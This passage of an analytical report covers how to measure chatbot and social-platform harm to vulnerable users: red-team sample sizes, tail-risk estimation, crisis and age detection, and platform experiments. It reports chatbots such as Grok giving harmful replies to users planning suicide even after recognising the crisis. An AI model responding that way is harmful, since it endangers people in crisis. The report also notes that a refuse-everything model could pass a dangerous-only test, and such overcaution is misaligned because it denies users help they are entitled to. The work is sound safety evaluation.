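Averaging across products also hides differences. Grok showed at least five harmful behaviors in 82.5% of its conversations, within the companions' range of 76.7% to 92.5%. The figure was 35.8% for Gemini, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude. As users moved from thinking to planning, Grok's rate rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%. Grok fully recognized the user's crisis in 85% of conversations, so recognizing danger was not enough to make it respond safely.

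With ten conversations per combination, results for a single chatbot and user are imprecise. If a chatbot's true rate of serious failure were 50%, ten conversations could easily produce anywhere from two failures to eight. The highest average, 33.4 harmful behaviors for the bully character with the widow who was planning suicide, probably overstates the true figure because it is the worst of 96 combinations.

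More conversations would make the averages more precise, but one invented person would still represent each type of user. Another 68-year-old widow might write differently and get different replies. The users' language and backgrounds were also specific to Singapore. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors but did not check GPT-5.4's labels on the conversations. Liao and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 may have been more sensitive to the explicit language of the planning stage. The large difference between the companions and the safest chatbots is more reliable than the ranking of users.

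### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a perfect result from ten conversations would have said little about safety. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well once n is more than about 30. For ten clean tests, the exact upper bound is 26%. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.3%, so the tests can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3,000 per million conversations.

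Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where researchers have recommended reporting an upper bound on the risk of surgical and other complications that have not yet occurred.

Widely used AI safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have a 73% chance of completing a 313-prompt test without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test the paper reviewed had 2,100.

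The bound is much weaker for a small group. If ten of 1,000 clean test conversations involve someone in crisis, the upper bound is 0.3% for users overall but 26% for people in crisis. To get a 0.3% bound for people in crisis too, the developer would need 1,000 clean conversations with them.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the use the developer wants to know about. A thousand slight rewordings of one question provide much less information than a thousand different questions. If every test is a single message, a clean result is weak evidence of what happens after 200 messages.

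### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

A chatbot can give different replies to the same message, so one safe reply doesn't show that the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

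Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. The researchers reduced the cost with importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They drew replies from a substitute model that fails more often than the one they were testing, then corrected for the difference:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is one of k replies from the substitute, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The fraction divides p, the tested model's probability of giving that reply, by q, the substitute's probability of giving it. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the substitute counts as a thousandth of a failure. The substitute produces plenty of failures to study, and weighting them by this fraction gives an estimate of the tested model's own failure rate.

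The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, the researchers could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, a brute-force sample of 500 replies would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. For each of 309 requests, they had another model write 25 versions with the same meaning. Rewording one request raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in 7 million to one in 700. A test that uses a single wording could therefore miss nearly all of the risk. But estimates for 30% of the reworded requests predicted how risky the worst of the other 70% would be, so a developer may not have to test every wording.

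This improves on the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who avoided repeated sampling by using the probability of one fixed bad reply as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any reply that their judge considers harmful. The judge is again an AI model and can make mistakes. Their method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed products such as ChatGPT, though the companies that make them could. The experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason before they answer, and a long conversation with someone in crisis would be harder to simulate.

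A low failure rate per reply can still leave some people at considerable risk. If each reply has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, someone who receives ten replies has a 0.1% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, while someone who receives 5,000 has a 39% chance. Heavy users can therefore suffer much of the harm even when every reply carries the same risk.

### How averaging hides harm in a trial

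These methods measure what a model does. Trials can measure how it affects people, but they can easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot lowers well-being by 0.5 standard deviations, a moderate effect, in 1% of users and does nothing to the rest. Average well-being falls by only 0.005 standard deviations.

For a trial with two equal arms, one with the chatbot and one without, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each is

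$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where d is the difference in average well-being between the arms, in standard deviations. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. With a d of 0.005, it needs roughly 630,000 people per arm. If the researchers could recruit only people in the affected group, d would be 0.5 and they would need about 63 per arm.

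The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect. If only 1 in 100 people is affected, including everyone makes the average effect 100 times smaller, so a trial limited to the affected group can be 10,000 times smaller. Finding those people takes much less work than running the larger trial. Even if researchers had to screen the general population, they would find 126 affected people among about 12,600.

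The advantage shrinks if the screening is inaccurate. If only half of the recruits are in the affected group, the average effect falls to 0.25 and the trial needs about 250 people per arm. If only a tenth are, it needs about 6,300 per arm. That is still 100 times fewer than a trial of all users would need, so even crude screening would help.

Counting severe outcomes is another option when the affected people are hard to identify. Suppose a severe outcome normally happens to 0.1% of people during the trial, but the chatbot causes it in half of the vulnerable 1%. The overall rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which a trial could detect with about 2,200 people per arm. This works only if the harm is large enough to push people past the threshold for a severe outcome, which a drop of half a standard deviation might not do.

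### What hard test sets say about real use

Developers can make up for the shortage of rare cases by collecting or writing the conversations that models handle worst and using them as a deliberately difficult test. OpenAI uses such conversations to score its models' responses to users in distress. If a model fails on 10% of 1,000 hard conversations, the developer has 100 failures to study.

Hard tests are good for finding faults and comparing versions of a model. If one version fails 20% of the test conversations and the next fails 8%, that is evidence that the model has improved on that kind of conversation. The 8% doesn't measure how often real conversations go wrong, because the developer chose the test for its difficulty. A test made up entirely of dangerous requests also can't show whether the new version is too cautious, because a model that refused everything might get a perfect score.

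To estimate a rate in real use, the developer also needs to know how often such conversations occur. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by its share of real traffic. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content. Self-harm made up 0.05% of requests in a collection of real conversations, and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying gives about one failure per 90,000 requests for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.)

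A team that ranked its work by these rates would put self-harm far down the list. The calculation corrects the exaggerated failure rate of a hard test, but it also brings back the problem with averages. Rare requests count for little, however much damage a bad reply can do. Yu and colleagues recommend accounting for severity as well. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of tests passed or failed, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm.

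Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and combined the failures with severity and estimated use. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6-sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, even though both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the researchers' estimate that ChatGPT has 59% of the relevant use and Claude 3%. The figure may help a regulator decide which company to examine first, but it doesn't show which chatbot is safer for a teenager. It also relies on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for help, and the researchers stress that it is not a count of people who were harmed.

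Developers can check whether progress on hard tests carries over to real use by scoring real conversations in the same way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each major ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The pattern held after they adjusted for the type of question, although they couldn't fully separate the effect of new models from other changes over time. Any gains those newer models made on curated safety tests did not show up in these users' conversations.

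## Can the people at highest risk be identified in time?

Tests can show which kinds of users a chatbot serves badly, but to protect those users, a company has to find them before they come to harm. Software can often recognize someone showing signs of crisis, but it is much worse at predicting who will come to serious harm later, even when that harm turns out to be highly concentrated.

Research on suicide shows that harm can be concentrated in an identifiable group even when very few people in that group are harmed. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of American mental health patients in which those an algorithm ranked in the top 5% for risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. But suicide is so rare over 90 days that only about 0.3% of the high-risk ratings were followed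 by a suicide in that time.

### How rarity produces false alarms

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of affected people whom a detector flags. Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it leaves alone. Neither tells a safety team how far to trust a flag. That depends on precision, the share of flagged people who really are affected:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1-c)(1-r)}$$

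Here s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and r is the share of users who are affected.

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 users for a condition that affects 0.07% of them, the weekly rate that OpenAI estimated for possible signs of psychosis or mania. The detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Affected users | Unaffected users |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 693 | 9,993 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 989,307 |

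Only about 6.5% of flags are right. Raising the specificity to 99.9% cuts false alarms to about 999 and raises precision to about 41%, so most flags are still wrong. If the condition affected 1% of users, half of the original detector's flags would be right.

Raising specificity usually lowers sensitivity, because the simplest way to avoid false alarms is to flag only the most obvious cases. If the stricter detector had a sensitivity of 70%, it would miss 210 affected users instead of 7, and its precision would be 33%. This trade-off led OpenAI to accept some false positives. False positives also accumulate with repeated checks. A detector with 99.9% specificity that checked everyone weekly would wrongly flag about 5% of unaffected users within a year, if its errors were independent.

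To measure a detector's accuracy, a company also needs reliable labels for its test cases. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time. They were judging whether a reply was desirable, which may be harder to agree on than whether a user is in crisis. Still, a company can't establish that a detector has 99.9% specificity if the experts who label the test cases make mistakes more often than once in a thousand.

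### Predicting suicide

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to sort patients by suicide risk, using medical histories and interviews that a chatbot company doesn't have. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies covering 315,309 people, 3,114 of whom died by suicide. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of patients classed as high-risk died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of those classed as lower-risk.

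The ratings had some predictive value, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide. The high-risk groups included 56% of the patients who died by suicide. The other 44% were among the lower-risk patients, who were far more numerous.

Results varied widely between studies. In one sample, the odds of suicide were about the same in both groups, while in another they were 37 times as high in the high-risk group. Large and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, which would make the ratings look better than they are. Treatment could have made the ratings look worse, because if extra care saved some high-risk patients, they would count as false alarms. The review also found no studies that tracked suicides over less than a month, so it provides little evidence on whether anyone can recognize a person in immediate danger.

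Machine learning has not solved the problem of identifying who will die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies published between 2015 and 2025. The algorithms for predicting suicide had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. In groups where 0.7% of people died by suicide in a year, about 6% of the people flagged did. In the general population, where the yearly rate is about one in 10,000, about 0.1% of the flags from an algorithm of similar strength would be correct. Spittal and colleagues consider the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to a hospital after self-harm.

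Some of the reviewed studies looked much better because of how researchers chose their samples. In one study of 218 people, 45% had attempted suicide, and about 84% of the algorithm's flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 11% would be correct in a population where 2% of people attempted suicide.

Earlier reviews were also discouraging. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of 17 models that classified people well overall but had "near zero" accuracy in predicting a future suicide. According to *Suicide risk assessment*, an analysis of 365 studies found that prediction had not improved over 50 years. That analysis considered risk factors one at a time, whereas a clinician would weigh many together.

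### Ways to find people at risk

A chatbot company can offer help without predicting a death. It can look for people who are already struggling, or for characteristics such as youth that make harm more likely, though each method misses different people.

| Source of information | Whom it misses | Privacy cost | Harm of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the user discloses | People who lie or never mention them | Low at first, but the company holds sensitive facts | Advice that doesn't fit the person |
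| Message content | People who use coded language or stay silent | Software, and sometimes staff, examine private conversations | A novelist or worried friend gets treated as suicidal |
| Patterns over time | New users and people with several accounts | The company must store and link conversations | A night-shift worker looks like someone who can't sleep |
| Age estimation | Minors who seem older | The company profiles everyone, and some adults must prove their age | Adults lose access, or children get the adult version |
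| Self-selection | People who don't think they are at risk | Low, though the choice itself may reveal a problem | Small, if the user can reverse the choice |
| Reports from others | Isolated people and those who hide their use | Relatives or strangers discuss the user's private life | A mistaken or malicious report brings unwanted intervention |

Message content can be a good source of warning signs when people talk openly. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An AI judge flagged all six, plus five others, which gave it a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 55%. With only six real cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The clinicians assessed only the conversations, and nobody checked what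 happened to the users afterward.

The precision is high partly because people choose Ash for help with their mental health, so 1% of its conversations contained these signs. If the rate were 0.15%, which is the share of weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning, the same accuracy would give a precision of about 15%. Self-selection can therefore make detection easier, but only among people who seek out such a product.

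Ash has a separate classifier that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm. In a larger sample of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that this classifier had missed, although the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One user explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colors for how close the user was to acting. Later messages that used only the code did not trigger the classifier. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, so an independent check would be valuable.

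Patterns over time may take too long to appear. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis, using new accounts linked to a parent. The parents received no alerts, even after an hour of messages about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. The wider tests produced four alerts, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that its systems can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, but the testers also saw failures well after that.

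Parents can also identify a child to the company by linking their account to the child's, but this helps only if a parent knows about the chatbot and gets involved. OpenAI has not disclosed how many accounts are linked, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Alerting a parent can also backfire if that parent is contributing to the child's distress.

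### Error rates in estimating age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that ChatGPT estimates a user's age using how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how they use it over time and the age they gave. It doesn't give an error rate. According to *كيف يعرف "شات جي بي تي" عمر المستخدم* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, the company's support page also mentions the general topics a user discusses. Estimating age this way means profiling adults as well as children.

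The best public figure for the system's error rate comes from a leak. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, so as many as 12 million could get the adult version. The number may be lower because some teenagers give their real age when they sign up.

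These reports don't give a rate for the opposite mistake, treating adults as teens. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users, misclassifying 1% of them would affect 7 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version and felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that predictions can change over time, so an adult who has been using the adult version can later be moved to the teen one.

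Common Sense Media's testers also tried to get ChatGPT to recognize adult accounts as belonging to teenagers. Over a week, they sent roughly 1,000 messages about things like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and it mentioned that age in a reply. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), people who state an age from 13 to 17 go into the teen version automatically, but evidently stating it in a conversation wasn't enough. An error rate can't be calculated from these messages, because many came from the same accounts.

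Researchers have had more success with text alone, though under easier conditions. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for clues that a user is a minor, such as school schedules and parental rules. It must determine whether each clue applies to the speaker, because a parent may mention a child's homework and an adult may recall school. On 1,665 artificial Chinese conversations, the system had a precision of 94% and a recall of 90%.

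Half of those conversations were from minors. If only 10% were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 62%. The actual precision could be higher, because the researchers deliberately chose adults who were easy to mistake for teenagers. People struggle with such cases too. Fifty adult readers averaged 72.6% accuracy on 40 conversations chosen to include many difficult ones. On the borderline cases, they averaged only 54.8%, barely better than guessing.

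Voice could help identify children too young to type easily. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to general-purpose AI models. Depending on the model and the recordings, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers wrongly placed the child over 13. The lowest rate came from clips of about 30 seconds and the highest from clips of about six seconds, with the same OpenAI model and the same group of children.

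Even these figures depend on what counts as an error. The OpenAI model often refused to answer about the short clips. Its error rate would be 14.7% if a product treated the person as a child whenever the model refused, and 80.1% if it treated them as an adult. A child who can keep trying will also often get through. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in 6.1% of its answers about clips with background noise, but over 27 attempts it judged 67.9% of the children to be over 13 at least once.

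Stewart and colleagues also found that a software library had garbled the audio before it reached Gemini, without producing an error message. Gemini then estimated an average age of 37 for children whose average age was seven. The study included no adults, so it can't show how often these models would mistake an adult for a child.

### Matching the response to the error rate

Whether a precision of 6.5% is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. Let B be the benefit of responding to someone who is affected, C the cost of responding to someone who isn't, and p the precision. Responding does more good than harm if

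$$pB > (1-p)C$$

At a precision of 6.5%, B has to be more than about 14 times C, because there are about 14 false alarms for every real case. At 41%, B only has to be more than about 1.4 times C.

A mild response can easily meet that standard. If a chatbot asks how someone is feeling or mentions a crisis line, a person who didn't need it loses a few seconds. Mild age protections are also a small inconvenience, though a greater one for adults. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the safer version, and adults can restore full access with a selfie. The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) from KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, says that minors may have less reason to evade safer settings if these don't spoil the service for them. A mild response may therefore also make age estimates more accurate.

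Restricting an account requires better evidence. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that only adults may use the company's chatbot and that it disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Users can get their accounts back by proving their age through Yoti, an outside verification service. Until they do, adults flagged by mistake can't use Claude or do any work that depends on it.

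Contacting the police is even harder to justify. In the example of a million users, a company that reported every flag would send officers to 9,993 unaffected people to reach 693 affected ones. A visit can frighten or endanger someone, and nobody can undo it. Users who heard about these visits might also stop telling the chatbot when they were in danger, which would make the detector less sensitive.

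A second check can remove many false alarms before a company takes a serious step. If a reviewer also had 99% sensitivity and specificity, and made errors unrelated to the detector's, about 686 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain, for a precision of 87%. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because a conversation that misleads software may mislead a person too. The reviewer would also have to read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were never affected. Zhang and colleagues want human review and a way to appeal in uncertain cases, and warn against letting an age estimate alone trigger high-stakes automated action.

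## What happened when platforms changed whom they protected?

Social platforms have mostly divided protection by simple criteria, such as a user's age or country, the severity of a post, or how famous an account is. They have seldom tried to identify the individual users most likely to come to harm. They usually introduced each change for a whole category at once, which makes it hard to isolate the change's effect. The exception is Project Daisy, Meta's test of hiding "like" counts, which had a control group.

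### Hiding like counts

Project Daisy hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users see the likes on their own. Meta announced it in November 2019, aiming to make teenagers less anxious about likes and, according to internal documents, to improve the company's reputation. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper by researchers at Harvard, reproduces the results from documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed. The table shows the average answers of about 5,500 younger and 5,900 older Instagram users after seven weeks.

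| Survey question | Younger, control | Younger, likes hidden | Older, control | Older, likes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often they compared their likes with other people's | 2.64 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| How much they cared about their likes | 2.92 | 2.80 | 2.72 | 2.63 |
| How easily they could see which posts were popular | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.46 | 3.32 |
| How good they felt when looking at their feed | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.39 | 3.37 |

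Comparison of likes fell nearly twice as much among younger users as among older ones. A measure applied to everyone can therefore help one group more, even if nobody selects that group in advance.

But younger users felt no better when they looked at their feeds. The Harvard paper's summary credits Daisy with positive effects on teenagers' well-being, but the improvement was on a different question, which asked whether hiding other people's like counts would make Instagram better or worse for them. Younger users who had tried it gave an average answer of 3.30, compared with 3.12 in the control group. They liked the idea slightly more, which doesn't mean they were happier. Because these are averages, the few teenagers most distressed by likes could still have benefited a lot. Meta could have checked for this by reporting separate results for those who compared themselves with others most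 before the test.

In Instagram's test of hiding likes, revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Across all users, clicks on ads fell by 0.9% and time on the app by 0.3%. Teenagers wrote 2.7% fewer comments, but the change in their time on the app was too small to distinguish from chance. If Meta assigned users at random, as companies normally do in such tests, these differences are causal evidence of the effects of hiding likes.

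Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020. They called the decision "a judgment call" and cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics. They advised against launching it on Facebook, where likes were not a top concern for users. Teenagers made up about 5% of Facebook's users. The Harvard paper argues that Daisy helped them as much on Facebook as on Instagram, so older users' indifference outweighed a benefit to a vulnerable minority.

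That would be a clear example of an average hiding the effect on a minority, but the evidence for it is shaky. The paper's table of Facebook results shows younger users worrying more about being judged when likes were hidden, while its text says they worried less. The table's columns may be swapped, since it also shows popular posts becoming easier to find.

Instagram finally launched the feature in May 2021 as an option that was off by default. It explained that hiding the counts had helped some people and annoyed others. The experiment doesn't show what this version achieved, because it tested hidden counts as the default. (The New Mexico ruling has since made hidden counts the default for minors in that state.)

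Optional tools can have very low uptake. Instagram's Take a Break feature prompts young users to pause after a set time. At one point, 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document reported by Michigan Public (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the reminders had helped less than the company hoped. He considered the low initial uptake irrelevant because Meta had made the feature the default for teenagers in late 2024.

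### Teen Accounts on Instagram

Meta introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and applied them automatically to Instagram users under 18. The accounts are private by default, limit who can send messages and use the strictest filter for sensitive content. Teenagers also get a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes of use each day, and their notifications are muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Like the New Mexico remedies, the accounts protect vulnerable teenagers without Meta having to identify them, but they do not cover vulnerable adults.

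Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of American users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions. The contrast with the 1.8% who used Take a Break suggests that defaults matter a great deal, even though the tools differ and the younger teenagers couldn't opt out on their own. The 97% figure measures how many teenagers have the protections, not whether they are safer.

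In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta says that teenagers placed in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It gives no figures and describes no comparison group, so outsiders can't check the claim. According to Dinzeo's *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram* (2026), Instagram's director of data science told the New Mexico jury in March 2026 that content banned under Meta's rules made up 0.35% of what teenagers saw. That figure alone can't show whether Teen Accounts reduced how much of this content they saw.

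Outside researchers have tested whether the tools work as advertised. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a September 2025 report from a children's advocacy group, Arturo Bejar and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy set up accounts for invented teenagers, parents and adult strangers. They tried 47 safety features that Meta had announced over the years:

- 30 got a red rating, because they were no longer available or the testers could get around them in less than three minutes.
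- Nine got a yellow rating, because they worked but had notable limitations, such as being off by default.
- Eight got a green rating, because they worked as described.

In tests in March 2025, an adult account could message a teenager who didn't follow it, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this before the second round of tests that summer. A filter meant to hide offensive comments also let bullying messages through.

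The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. A filter that a tester can get around in three minutes may still protect a teenager who never tries to get around it. The researchers also worked from a list of Meta's announcements, some of which described tools the company had since dropped. The red ratings are therefore good evidence that Meta's promises were unreliable, but weaker evidence about how much protection a typical teenager gets.

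Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson also said that it misstated how the tools work and how families use them (Irish Examiner, *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*), and repeated the claim that teenagers were seeing less sensitive content. That claim could be true even if most of the tools are faulty, because a few default settings might account for most of the reduction.

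A second audit, published in June 2026, supports the idea that much of the protection comes from default settings. The Cybersafety Research Center, run by New York University and Northeastern University, tested 86 youth safety features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, and only 35 passed. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that 66% of Instagram's features failed, which works out to 19 of 29. (A Northeastern chart lists 20, but its platform totals don't add up to the 51 failures reported overall.) By the time of the audit, Instagram stopped adults from starting a conversation with a teenager who didn't follow them, but adults could reply without restriction if the teenager wrote first. Meta said this exception was intentional.

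The share of Instagram features that passed was about twice the share that got a green rating in 2025, but the second audit used different criteria and left out parental controls, so the difference doesn't show that Instagram improved. In the second audit, every tool for preventing bullying and similar behavior failed on all four platforms, and only a third of the tools for limiting compulsive use succeeded. In Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, the lead researcher, Laura Edelson, says that making the safest setting the default works very well, as does removing a risky feature for the youngest users. TikTok, for example, gives children under 13 a version in which they can only watch.

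After the launch, child advocacy groups surveyed teenagers and found that nearly 60% of those aged 13 to 15 reported unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months, according to *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It's Not Working* (Alter, 2025). Meta called the survey "deeply subjective". Without a matching survey from before September 2024, we can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. Instagram's own 2021 survey of bad experiences isn't a suitable baseline because it asked about a single week.

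Meta could measure the effect of Teen Accounts by comparing users' experiences in the weeks just before and after they turn 18, when the automatic protections stop applying. It may soon be able to test other protections too. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). If Meta introduced some of these measures in a random half of the states first, researchers could compare the two halves.

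### YouTube's limits on repetition

In November 2023, YouTube announced that it would limit repeated recommendations of certain videos to teenagers in the United States, and it later extended the policy to other countries. The limits cover videos that compare physical features and favor some types over others, idealize particular body weights or fitness levels, or show intimidation or fights without physical contact. YouTube reasoned that these videos may be harmless individually but may damage some teenagers' view of themselves when watched repeatedly.

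A cap on repetition is an unusual way to target concentrated exposure, because it applies to everyone but affects only the people who see the most. Suppose 100 teenagers see 1,000 of these videos between them, and one teenager accounts for 500. A cap of 50 per person would reduce that teenager's exposure by 90%, and if nobody else exceeded the cap, it wouldn't affect the other 99. But it also wouldn't help a teenager who could be harmed by ten videos.

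YouTube's announcement gave neither the size of the cap nor any measured effect, so it is evidence only of what the company decided to do. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) provides outside evidence on harmful recommendations in general, using test accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The younger accounts encountered more harmful videos than the older ones, and YouTube had a larger overall share of harmful videos than the other platforms, especially for the 13-year-old accounts. These results are discouraging for protection by age, but they don't show whether an account repeatedly got the same theme, which YouTube's policy is meant to prevent.

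### Concentrating enforcement on the gravest violations

In January 2025 Meta changed what its automated systems look for on Facebook and Instagram. The systems would still search for illegal content and the most severe violations, but Meta would rely more on users to report less severe ones. It also required more confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it. Meta said it would still automatically hide other harmful content, such as bullying, from teenagers.

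Meta made the change because of wrongful removals. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

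Meta's mistakes can fall in number without its decisions becoming more accurate. If a company removes 1,000 posts and 150 of those removals are mistakes, it can halve its mistakes just by removing half as many posts. Meta did take action on less content in several categories in early 2025.

Precision, here the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. If Meta calculated all these figures the same way, its accuracy improved, but by less than the 75% drop in mistakes in the United States might suggest.

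Over the same period, violent and graphic content made up a growing share of what people saw on Facebook. The table combines the prevalence figures from these reports with those in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
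| Q2 2025 | Higher, no figure stated | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in a year and a half, rising by about 14 views per 10,000. Meta's explanations for the first half of 2025 are the best evidence that the new policy contributed, since the company had no incentive to blame a change it was promoting. How much the policy contributed is unclear, because there was no control group and Meta changed its measurements along the way. A labeling change had already raised the figure in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In March 2026 Meta said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, so the latest figure may not be fully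 comparable with the earlier ones.

Bullying changed less. Its prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. That was still below the 0.08–0.09% that *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Bickert, 2022) reported for Facebook three years earlier. Prevalence rose again in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta again cited changes in labeling. The data therefore don't show that the policy caused a lasting increase in bullying.

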